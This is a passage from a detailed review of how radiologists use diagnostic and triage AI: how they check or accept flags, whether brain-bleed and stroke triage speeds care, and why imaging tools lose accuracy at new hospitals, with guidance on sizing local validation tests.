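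If the radiologists had dismissed every suspected clot that the software had not flagged, they would have agreed with it more often but missed at least 19 clots. They would also have avoided up to 18 false alarms, though some of those patients may have had a clot that treatment had already dissolved. The radiologists therefore had reason to doubt a finding that the software had not flagged, but not a good reason to withdraw it.

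The clot study's figures on speed and deaths don't show whether the software helped, either. The average time to a diagnosis rose from 3.57 hours before the software was introduced to 3.72 hours after. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues sometimes call this reading time, but the clock starts when a doctor orders the scan, so the time includes any wait for the scanner and for a radiologist. A radiologist could therefore read twice as fast without changing the average much.

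The number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The researchers say productivity may have improved, but they acknowledge that changes in staffing or demand could also explain the increase. Monthly scans across the system grew from about 300 in 2013 to 900 in 2020, and most of that growth came before the software arrived.

The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The share of patients who died within a year was stable at just under 12%, but the share who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. This comparison can't show whether the software was harmful or safe, because more of the later patients came from emergency departments and some were scanned during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers plan to estimate its effects by comparing sites that adopted it at different times, and by comparing patients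 whose scans went to different radiologists more or less by chance.

### Lung nodules in British hospitals

*Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 39 people about Veye Lung Nodules, software that marks and measures lung nodules on CT scans. The interviewees included 11 senior radiologists and three trainees, as well as patients, managers and outside experts. When they were interviewed in 2022, British hospitals had been using the software for between six months and more than five years.

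Most of the radiologists described checking the AI results. One read the lungs as usual, then went through the software's marks and returned to the images if a mark was on something new, to see whether it was real. The chest department at Urbanside has almost the same routine. Others explained how they recognised false marks, such as those on a blood vessel or a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and said that ignoring them took little time.

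They had also learned where the software was likely to miss something. One radiologist said it could overlook growths inside the main airways and even large masses near the middle of the chest, where blood vessels enter the lungs. Radiologists who know this can search those areas carefully themselves, even where the software has marked nothing. At Urbanside, by contrast, most of the checking that Lebovitz and her colleagues describe began with a mark the software had made.

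One senior radiologist had begun to rely on the software more and no longer manipulated the images to make nodules stand out, because the software would pick up "basically everything that looks like a nodule". The radiologist still checked unconvincing marks against the unmarked images. In effect, the software searched for nodules and the radiologist rejected false alarms. This saves time, but it makes the radiologist less likely than before to find a nodule that the software misses.

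Whether that matters depends on how many nodules the software misses, which can't be judged from the interviews. Farič and colleagues collected no figures on the software's performance or on how often it changed a report. The answer may also differ between hospitals, because each could adjust the software's sensitivity for its own patients. The radiologists valued this adjustment. *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, the field study from Denmark and Kenya, similarly concluded that the usefulness of AI depends on how flexible and configurable it is.

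These accounts probably make radiologists seem more careful with the software than they are on average. Some interviewees were chest specialists, most of whom had experience with the software. Another 27 clinicians never replied to the invitation. The developer's project manager supplied the first contacts, although the researchers were independent and the developer had no influence on the findings. Experienced radiologists worried that less experienced colleagues would trust the software's marks too much and call patients back for needless scans, but few of those colleagues took part.

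### Confidence and the first opinion

Radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses seems to affect how they use AI results. In *Radiologists' Usage of Diagnostic AI Systems*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) used observations and interviews at a German university hospital to study what happened when stroke-diagnosis software confirmed or contradicted a radiologist's opinion. The radiologists developed different ways of using the software, depending on their diagnostic self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability to diagnose. Being confirmed or contradicted could in turn change that belief.

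*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) shows more directly what happens when software contradicts a correct opinion. In the experiment, 47 medical students and junior doctors thought aloud while diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Each judged one case without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. They were told the AI was 90% accurate. In every case, the CT image and a table of lung measurements pointed to the right answer.

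Without advice, 77% of participants got the diagnosis right, compared with 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 participants who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first leaned towards the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave it in the end, so at least 12 abandoned a correct opinion. One participant thought it would be stupid not to believe the system "since it has learned it". Another tried not to look at the advice, to avoid being distracted.

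These participants had little experience, and the AI was wrong in half of the assisted cases. The researchers calculate that participants would have been correct in about 87% of cases if the AI had really been right 90% of the time, compared with 77% unaided. Following the software can therefore help novices on average, even when they are poor at catching its errors.

*Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, a study with ethics approval from a Singapore university, covers 17 radiologists from one department. Each had read at least 500 mammograms with AI in a reading trial, where they reviewed its output alongside their own interpretation. Because the trial used the AI this way, this is weak evidence of what they would do on a busy day in an ordinary clinic, with nobody studying them.

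### Counting clicks and watching people read

When a radiologist reports a clot after an AI flag, the hospital's records don't show whether the radiologist had already found it, confirmed it on the preview slice or accepted the alert without looking. Even the hover log doesn't reliably separate these cases.

An observer in the room has a better chance of learning what a radiologist thought before seeing the AI result. At Urbanside, the researchers often heard this first opinion before the result came up. In the COPD experiment, thinking aloud served the same purpose. Observers can also ask why a radiologist rejected an AI mark, although radiologists may take more care than usual when watched.

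Observation is much less useful for counting rare events. Someone who watched radiologists read 1,000 of the clot scans would see only about 17 rejected flags and 16 clots reported without a flag. That is too few to show whether radiologists are rejecting flags less often or whether one radiologist differs from another. Electronic records cover every scan, day and night, for years, without an observer beside the radiologists.

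Researchers can interview people in many hospitals, but the answers depend on the questions. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, includes one in which 12 Italian radiologists discussed a hypothetical AI. Their answers show what they expected, not how radiologists use AI in practice.

Radiologists also have to justify their diagnoses to other people, which is hard to study through click records or a single reading session. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) looks at breast screening and the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. It examines how doctors show one another that a decision is sound, so it gives no rate of following or ignoring AI. A colleague can fit an explanation to the listener and try again if it isn't understood, but software that provides only a mark leaves the radiologist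 to supply the reason. She may therefore reject a mark she suspects is right because she couldn't defend it in a meeting, and this would appear in the records as ordinary disagreement.

Hospitals could combine the two methods by asking radiologists to enter a provisional answer on a random sample of scans before the AI result appears. The clot software would need few changes, since its alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. Comparing the provisional answer, the AI result and the signed report would show how often the software changed a diagnosis, though later tests would be needed to show whether the changes were right.

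## Does AI that flags brain bleeds and other urgent findings speed up care?

Triage software is meant to get urgent scans read sooner, and it can when scans wait in a long queue and the software moves suspicious ones to the front. Pop-up alerts alone have made little or no difference in most studies. Alerts for blood clots in the lungs nearly always appeared after the radiologist had opened the scan, so they could hardly have made anyone read it sooner. Evidence that patients do better is limited.

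### From the scanner to the flag

Most research on triage tools concerns intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Doctors look for it with a head CT, on which fresh blood looks brighter than the surrounding brain. The bleed can grow within the first few hours, and about half of deaths occur within a day, according to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*.

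When the scan is finished, the hospital's system sends a copy to the software, and a neural network scores it. If the score is above the cut-off, the software may mark the patient's name, open a pop-up on the radiologist's screen or move the scan up the worklist. AuntMinnie's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* describes a pop-up at Sheba Medical Center in Israel with a highlight over the suspected bleed. Scans that score below the cut-off usually keep their place in the worklist.

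Radiologists can act on this kind of flag more easily than on an AI diagnosis, because they are going to read the scan anyway. They only have to read it sooner, and they don't need to know why the software flagged it. If the flag is false, they read a non-urgent scan early and other patients wait a few minutes longer. This is why the Urbanside managers tolerated false alarms from their chest triage tool.

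The argument holds only if the flag changes nothing but the order in which radiologists read scans. A pop-up that highlights part of the brain also suggests a diagnosis.

### How many flags are real

The table shows how a hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity would perform on 1,000 scans from a busy emergency department and 1,000 from a clinic where bleeds are rare.

| | 10% of scans show a bleed | 2% of scans show a bleed |
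|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 54 | about 59 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62.5% | about 23% |

The software raises about as many false alarms in the clinic as in the emergency department, because most patients in both places have no bleed. The number of real bleeds is four-fifths lower in the clinic, so a smaller share of the alerts are correct (a lower positive predictive value). A radiologist who moved to the clinic from the emergency department might think the software had got much worse.

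Disease frequency can vary this much within one hospital. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* found bleeds in 38.4% of patients with major injuries and 9.6% of those with minor ones. About 90% of the flags from the tool in the example would be correct in the first group, and 61% in the second.

Three studies of software in working hospitals are consistent with the arithmetic. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,017 emergency patients scanned after a university hospital installed software from the company Aidoc. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Voter, Meram and colleagues, 2021) reports results from running Aidoc's software on 3,605 emergency scans that radiologists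 in Wisconsin had already read. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes data from a US service for veterans whose radiologists read scans sent from elsewhere. The service used a different product, and the evaluation covered 61,704 scans.

| | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were correct |
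|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyam and colleagues | 14.3% | 87.2% | 93.9% | 70.5% |
| Voter and colleagues | 9.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Del Gaizo and colleagues | 2.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 21.1% |

Bleeds were rarer in Wisconsin than in Seyam's hospital, but the Wisconsin flags were right more often because the software raised false alarms on 2.3% of scans without a bleed, compared with 6.1%. In the veterans' service, nearly four in five flags were wrong.

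Better software would help, but it would still raise many false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 analysis of 51 studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. If 2% of scans showed bleeds, about seven in ten flags from a tool that accurate would be false.

### What the software gets wrong

Many false alarms have causes that a radiologist can recognise quickly. Of the 157 in Seyam's hospital, 37 came from defects left by surgery or an old stroke, 31 from image artefacts and 24 from tumours. Others had no apparent cause, including a large flag across the opening at the base of the skull. Ridley reports in *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* that 77% of the false alarms in Wisconsin came from harmless things that look bright on CT.

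Seyam and colleagues found that the software missed some types of bleeding more often than others. It caught 139 of 141 cases with more than one type, but only 74 of 107 subdural haemorrhages, which lie between the brain and its outer covering. It caught nine of the 27 old subdural bleeds. Missing old bleeds is tolerable when the software is used to order a queue, since they are seldom the most urgent cases. The software also missed seven of 31 fresh bleeds in the fluid-filled space around the brain. All seven were in the furrows of the brain's surface, which makes a burst aneurysm, the most dangerous cause, less likely.

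On the same scans, the Wisconsin neuroradiologists missed six bleeds and raised four false alarms, while the software missed 27 and raised 74. These counts slightly understate the errors of both, because the researchers assumed that any answer on which the two agreed was correct. Still, a specialist who relaxed because a scan had no flag would be relying on the less accurate reader. Seyam and colleagues warn of this false sense of security and recommend keeping the most severely injured patients out of the system. At their hospital, a radiologist is already at the scanner for those patients.

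A missed bleed becomes more dangerous if the software moves low-scoring scans to the back of the queue. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated reordering the queue for chest X-rays and looked for a way to counteract the very long waits this could cause for urgent cases the software had missed. A hospital could, for instance, limit how long any scan waits, whatever its score.

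### Pop-ups and reordered queues

Turnaround time is the time from a finished scan to a finished report. It consists of the wait until a radiologist opens the scan and the time spent reading it. A triage flag can shorten only the wait.

O’Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, tried three ways of delivering the same flags in a busy neuroradiology department between September 2017 and March 2019. They began with a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked the flagged scans in the worklist, and finally used the flags to change the order of reading. The pop-up and the mark had no effect on waiting or turnaround. With reordering, scans that the software had flagged waited 12.02 minutes on average and the others 15.45, after adjustment for the length of the queue. The result prompted a commentary by Bhalla and O'Connor (2021),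 in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*

Part of that gap of about three and a half minutes comes from making other patients wait longer. Reordering a queue doesn't make anyone read faster, so the time saved on flagged scans is added to the wait for the others. If 15% of scans were flagged (an invented figure), each flagged scan would be read about 2.9 minutes sooner and each of the others about half a minute later. That is a good trade if the flagged patients are the ones in danger, but a worse one if most of the flags are false.

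A later study of pop-ups reached the same result as O'Neill's first phase. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024) covers 9,954 head CTs, which radiologists read without AI for seven weeks in 2021 and with Aidoc's pop-up for nine weeks later that year. Reports on scans with a bleed took 147.1 minutes on average without AI and 149.9 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Cody Savage and colleagues ran the study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. They conclude that it doesn't support using AI assistance to find bleeds. That conclusion is fair for pop-ups, but the hospital didn't test reordering, so the study can't confirm or contradict the results of O'Neill's third phase.

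Report times can also be misleading. In Seyam's hospital, radiologists phone the emergency department with the result before they write the report, so the department may know about a bleed long before the report is ready. Seyam and colleagues therefore measured the time to the phone call, which averaged 70 minutes before they installed the software and 63 afterwards, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The software showed a pop-up but did not reorder the worklist, and part of the comparison fell in the pandemic, so the seven-minute gain is weak evidence of an effect.

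### Only a queue can be reordered

A flag can shorten a patient's wait when other scans are in the queue. If 12 scans are ahead of a patient with a bleed, and one radiologist reads them in order at five minutes each, an hour passes before anyone opens that patient's scan. If the software moves the scan to the front, the wait is at most five minutes. When no scans are waiting, the radiologist opens it at once with or without a flag, and the flag may not be ready yet. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that the software took 11.9 minutes and the radiologists 70.9. An early flag could have been useful at that hospital, but the study measured the software's speed, not how soon anyone acted on a flag.

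Hospitals already sort scans by whether the ordering doctor marked them routine or "stat" (immediate). O'Neill's team found that waiting made up more than 90% of the turnaround time for routine scans and more than 60% for stat scans, Health Imaging reports. Reordering the list shortened the wait for every class, most of all for routine scans, which would otherwise sit at the bottom.

Other studies also found that radiologists read flagged scans sooner. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, the median delay before a radiologist opened an outpatient's scan was 326 minutes without a flag and 35 minutes with one. For emergency patients, it was 16 minutes without a flag and 14 with one. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) let their software upgrade routine head CTs to stat for three months. *Machine Learning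 Applications in the Neuro ICU* reports that 60 patients were moved up and that the median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. The 512-minute figure is for scans that stayed routine, so the difference reflects the length of the ordinary queue as much as the quality of the software.

Results are similar for blood clots in the lungs. Kiran Batra and colleagues compared scans from before and after their hospital began using AI to reorder the reading queue. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams* reports that the average wait for patients with a clot fell from 33.4 minutes to 21.4, while reading time barely changed, from 26.5 minutes to 26.3. Medical Xpress (2023) adds that during regular hours only routine scans benefited, not urgent or stat ones.

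Reordering saves the most time on routine scans, so an outpatient with an unsuspected bleed may have their scan read hours sooner. But bleeds are probably least common in routine scans, so more of the flags will be false, and the software will move many patients without a bleed to the front of the queue.

Services that read scans for many distant hospitals often have queues too. *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a retrospective comparison, found that radiologists opened scans 13.7 minutes sooner and finished reports 26.6 minutes sooner with AI triage. Opening scans sooner accounts for only about half of the 26.6 minutes, so something else must have changed. A 2026 study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, also found faster reports, but the software both ordered the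 list and drafted the reports, and the study could not separate the two effects.

### What a false flag costs

In the example emergency department, the AI raises 54 false alarms per 1,000 scans. If each took the radiologist an extra minute, they would add less than an hour of work. Seyam and colleagues saw no disruption from their false alarms, which were easy to recognise. But Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down, because radiologists have to check whether each detection is real.

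Errors in the report would be a more serious problem. In Birmingham, out of 1,000 patients without a bleed, radiologists wrongly reported one in about two without AI and about seven with it (a specificity of 99.8% and 99.3%). The two groups came from different months, so the software may not have caused the increase, but it is what one would expect if radiologists occasionally accepted a false flag. A patient with a wrongly reported bleed may have to stay for another scan or stop taking blood thinners. Sensitivity did not improve significantly, at 98.6% without AI and 98.9% with it, as the radiologists already missed so few bleeds that the software could add little.

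False alarms do more harm if the alert also goes to surgeons or neurologists. Seyam and colleagues suggest that the software should notify other teams only after the radiologist has confirmed the bleed with a click. This delays the alert somewhat, but surgeons who get false alerts most nights may start responding more slowly.

False alarms may be worth checking when the software looks for something radiologists miss more often. Researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, ran Aidoc's software for brain aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on 3,856 scans that radiologists had read without it. The software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). It detected 84.6% of the aneurysms, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists, but 78.2% of its positive results were correct, compared with 92.7% of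 theirs. These percentages imply that the software raised about 46 false alarms and missed about 30 aneurysms that the radiologists had found. Slightly more than half of the flags that were new to the radiologists would therefore have been real aneurysms, a far higher share than the mammogram readers at Urbanside saw.

The Northwell radiologists did not see the AI's flags while reading, so the study shows what they could have gained from the flags but not whether they would have accepted them. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025), AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' sensitivity for aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain's arteries, and both junior and senior radiologists took longer to read the scans.

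### Strokes

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. In a thrombectomy, a doctor passes a thin tube into an artery, usually at the groin, and pulls the clot out. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, and many patients first arrive at a hospital that can't do the procedure. Triage software for these strokes often alerts the stroke team by phone, so its effect doesn't depend only on when a radiologist opens the scan.

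Studies that compare patients before and after the software was introduced tend to find faster treatment. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes one study of 262 thrombectomy patients in which the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 15 minutes and the time for transfers between hospitals fell by 37 minutes. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, also found a shorter time to the procedure among 222 patients. One of them works for the company that makes the software. Stroke teams constantly work to cut these delays, so some of the improvement might have happened without AI.

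*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) followed 265 patients transferred from two smaller hospitals in Catalonia to a specialist centre, 129 before neurologists there began to receive the AI results and 136 after. The local hospitals did not call the ambulance sooner, which was the main effect the study tested for. The median time from arrival to the call was 59 minutes before and 61 after.

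Even so, after adjustment, patients reached the procedure about 31 minutes sooner. Olive-Gadea and colleagues link this to fewer repeated scans. The local hospitals took a CT of the arteries for 28% of these patients before the change and 81% afterwards, so the specialist centre less often had to scan them again. The researchers had hoped the software would make the artery scan unnecessary, not more common. A hospital could scan the arteries on arrival without buying AI, although the software may have prompted the change.

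The later patients had also arrived sooner after their symptoms began (a median of 100 minutes versus 207), and more of them had a blocked large artery (49% versus 31%). The researchers didn't adjust for either difference, and both could lead a team to treat patients faster.

### Do patients do better?

After the software flags a scan, someone still has to open it, phone the emergency department, call a specialist and begin treatment, and a delay at any of these steps can cancel out the time saved earlier. In Seyam's hospital, the average time until the emergency department called in a specialist was 166 minutes before the software was introduced and 163 minutes after, although the radiologists may have been phoning seven minutes sooner.

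The death rate among patients with bleeds hardly changed either, at 16.4% before and 16.8% after. Seyam and colleagues think a triage tool is unlikely to lower mortality while there is no specific treatment for these bleeds. They hope earlier control of blood pressure could still leave survivors less disabled, but they did not measure that. *CATalyze-AI* studied a condition that has an effective treatment, and patients got it sooner, but disability after 90 days was about the same in both groups. The study had 265 patients, many of whom never had the procedure, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

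The most favourable result is a shorter hospital stay. *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE* (Petry, Lansky and colleagues, 2022) looked back at patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. According to the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, those with brain bleeds stayed 10.92 days on average before the hospital adopted AI triage and 9.62 days afterwards. A reduction of 1.3 days is large for opening a scan some minutes earlier. Early treatment may have stopped some bleeds from growing, but hospitals change in many ways over three and a half years, and shorter stays can also come from discharging people sooner.

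## Why does an imaging AI tool lose accuracy at a new hospital, and how can the hospital test it?

Aidoc's brain-bleed software raised false alarms more than twice as often at the hospital studied by Seyam and colleagues as in Wisconsin. Gaps like this are common because a new hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those the tool was trained on, and the maker may have set the cut-off for different patients. Some tools have also learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. *External validation*, which means testing a tool on patients from places that supplied none of its training data, often reveals such problems. A hospital can run a similar test on its own scans, but the test needs far more patients with the disease than a typical small pilot includes.

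### How much accuracy tools lose

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested image-reading algorithms on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was at least 0.05 for 42 of them and at least 0.10 for 21. If an AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the tool ranks a healthy scan above a diseased one in 20 of every 100 pairs instead of 10.

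Fewer than 5% of the algorithms improved by 0.05 or more, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* Chance alone would have raised about as many scores as it lowered, so the general decline is real. The figures for individual algorithms are less certain because the outside test sets were smaller than the development sets. Yu and her co-authors found that no feature of the studies was associated with a larger or smaller loss, so a hospital can't tell from a published description which tools will keep their accuracy.

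Other reviews also found that performance drops on outside data. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, covered 535 studies, but only 77 allowed a direct comparison with outside data. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that all six recent models it examined did worse on outside data. Specificity often fell most, which radiologists would notice as more false alarms.

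### Different patients, different machines

One of those six models detected fractures. Its developers had trained it on younger patients, and its specificity dropped sharply when researchers tested it on older ones. Older people have more healed fractures and worn joints, which a model trained on few such cases may misclassify as fresh injuries.

Differences between scanners also reduce accuracy. A network works on pixel values, which change with the make of the machine, the radiation dose, the slice thickness and the processing that sharpens the image. Radiologists learn to disregard such differences, but a network can do so only if its training prepared it for them. *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Prediction Model*, a review of AI for prostate MRI, attributes the poor results of many models outside the hospital that built them to differences in scanners, scanning protocols and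 patient populations. It also describes models trained on scans assessed under version 2.0 of PI-RADS, the standard system for scoring prostate MRI. Their performance fell towards chance on data from version 2.1.

Accuracy can differ even between two sets of patients from one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. The second set ended eleven months later, in January 2022, but the two periods largely overlapped, so time may not fully explain the difference.

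### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a less obvious cause. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labeling software there also counted pneumonia when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

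The researchers trained the same type of network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then tested each version on new patients. The table shows the AUC.

| Trained on X-rays from | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues combined the NIH and Mount Sinai test patients, the network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931, far above its AUC at either hospital alone. They also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861. The AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly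 just by identifying the hospital. In about 25%, both patients came from the same hospital, so knowing the hospital gives a tie, which counts as half. Together these give 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86.

The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

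Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the machine was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

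To test whether networks use such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on a mix of patients from both and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the mixed patients but only 0.641 in Indiana. Tested only on patients from the training hospitals, the second network would have seemed much better, even though it did worse at a new hospital.

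The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai training images did not have that problem. Its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but the first figure was inflated, and 0.815 was the best of the three results there. Training on images from several hospitals may well have helped, but the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to be sure.

External validation doesn't expose every shortcut. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the collapse. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that has learned to detect the tube could do well at any hospital where doctors use these tubes. It could then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

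### A cut-off set somewhere else

A tool can rank scans well at a new hospital and still raise too many false alarms. Suppose the maker sets the cut-off at 0.5, and the hospital's images raise every score by 0.1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scans, so it stays the same. But a healthy scan that would have scored 0.45 now scores 0.55, and the tool flags it.

Zech and colleagues saw much larger shifts. They plotted each network's predicted risk of pneumonia against the actual rate, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai network at NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. The same score therefore corresponded to very different risks at different hospitals.

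Moving the cut-off corrects a shift in the scores, but it doesn't improve how well a network ranks patients. Zech and colleagues reset the cut-off on each test set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The Mount Sinai network then had a specificity of 43% at its own hospital, 17.5% at NIH and 9% in Indiana, where it would have flagged 91 of every 100 patients without pneumonia.

### Testing the tool on the hospital's own scans

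The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, approved its first formal guidance on imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. The ACR asks hospitals to test tools locally before using them and to track the results (ACR, 2026). *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence: a test on the hospital's own data, a limited trial, full use and continued surveillance.

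In the first stage, the tool can run silently, processing real scans while its results stay hidden from the radiologists. Its errors then can't harm anyone, and the radiologists' reports stay independent of it. A silent run also uncovers practical faults, such as a connection that sends children's X-rays to a tool meant for adults.

Before looking at any results, the hospital has to decide how it will establish the correct diagnosis for each scan. Biopsies or later scans are best where they exist. Otherwise, at least two radiologists should label the scans without seeing the AI result. The Urbanside managers relied on one radiologist's label and were unsure whether the tool or the label was wrong. Labeling every scan this way is expensive, so a hospital could start from the signed reports and have experts reread every scan on which the report and the tool disagree. The experts should also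 reread a random sample of the other scans, because the report and the tool may both have missed the same disease. If they find no missed disease in 100 scans that both called healthy, the true rate of missed disease in such scans could still be as high as about 3%, so the hospital should use a larger sample when the disease is dangerous.

The test should include every eligible scan, in order, from a fixed starting date. Hand-picked cases tend to be clear examples of disease or health, so the tool scores better on them than it would in routine use. Hand-picking also distorts the share of patients who have the disease, which changes the share of the tool's flags that are correct. This is one reason to distrust a tool that does better on outside data than on data from the site where it was developed. A summary of the review by Yu and colleagues also mentions data leakage, in which information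 from the test cases gets into the training data.

The hospital should then calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each scanner, department and age group. If it calculates only one AUC for all patients, it can repeat the mistake of the mixed test set on a smaller scale. For example, recognising Mount Sinai's ward machines would have raised a tool's AUC on ward and emergency patients combined, but not within either department.

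If the software allows a different cut-off, the hospital can choose one using half of the cases and test it on the other half, because using the same cases for both makes the tool look better than it is. If the cut-off is fixed, the hospital only needs to decide whether the tool is good enough without adjustment.

The managers can make that decision more honestly if they wrote down their minimum figures beforehand. They should also count the real findings that the tool flagged but the radiologists' reports left out, and the false flags that came with them. A silent run can't show whether radiologists would accept the extra findings, so the next step is a trial with a few radiologists.

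### How many scans the test needs

A sensitivity measured on a limited number of patients is only an estimate. The number of diseased patients needed for a given precision is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 patients with the disease. If one scan in ten shows the disease, the hospital has to collect about 1,380 scans.

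| Margin of error | Diseased patients | Scans if 10% are diseased | Scans if 2% are diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 138 | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| 3 points | 384 | 3,840 | 19,200 |

A department that does 50 of these scans a day would need four weeks to collect 1,380 and about four and a half months to collect 6,900. Measuring specificity takes no extra scans, because 1,380 scans include about 1,240 without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity near 90% to within 2 points. If the 138 diseased patients are split evenly between two scanners, the margin of error for sensitivity on each scanner grows to about 7 points, and measuring each to within 5 points would take twice as many scans.

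Small pilots can lead a hospital to the wrong decision. Suppose it tries a tool on 200 scans, 20 of them with disease, and will buy it if it finds at least 18 of the 20. A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% has a 21% chance of passing, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 32% chance of failing. Even finding all 20 is weak evidence, because the better tool does so only about one time in eight and could just as well find 16 the next month.

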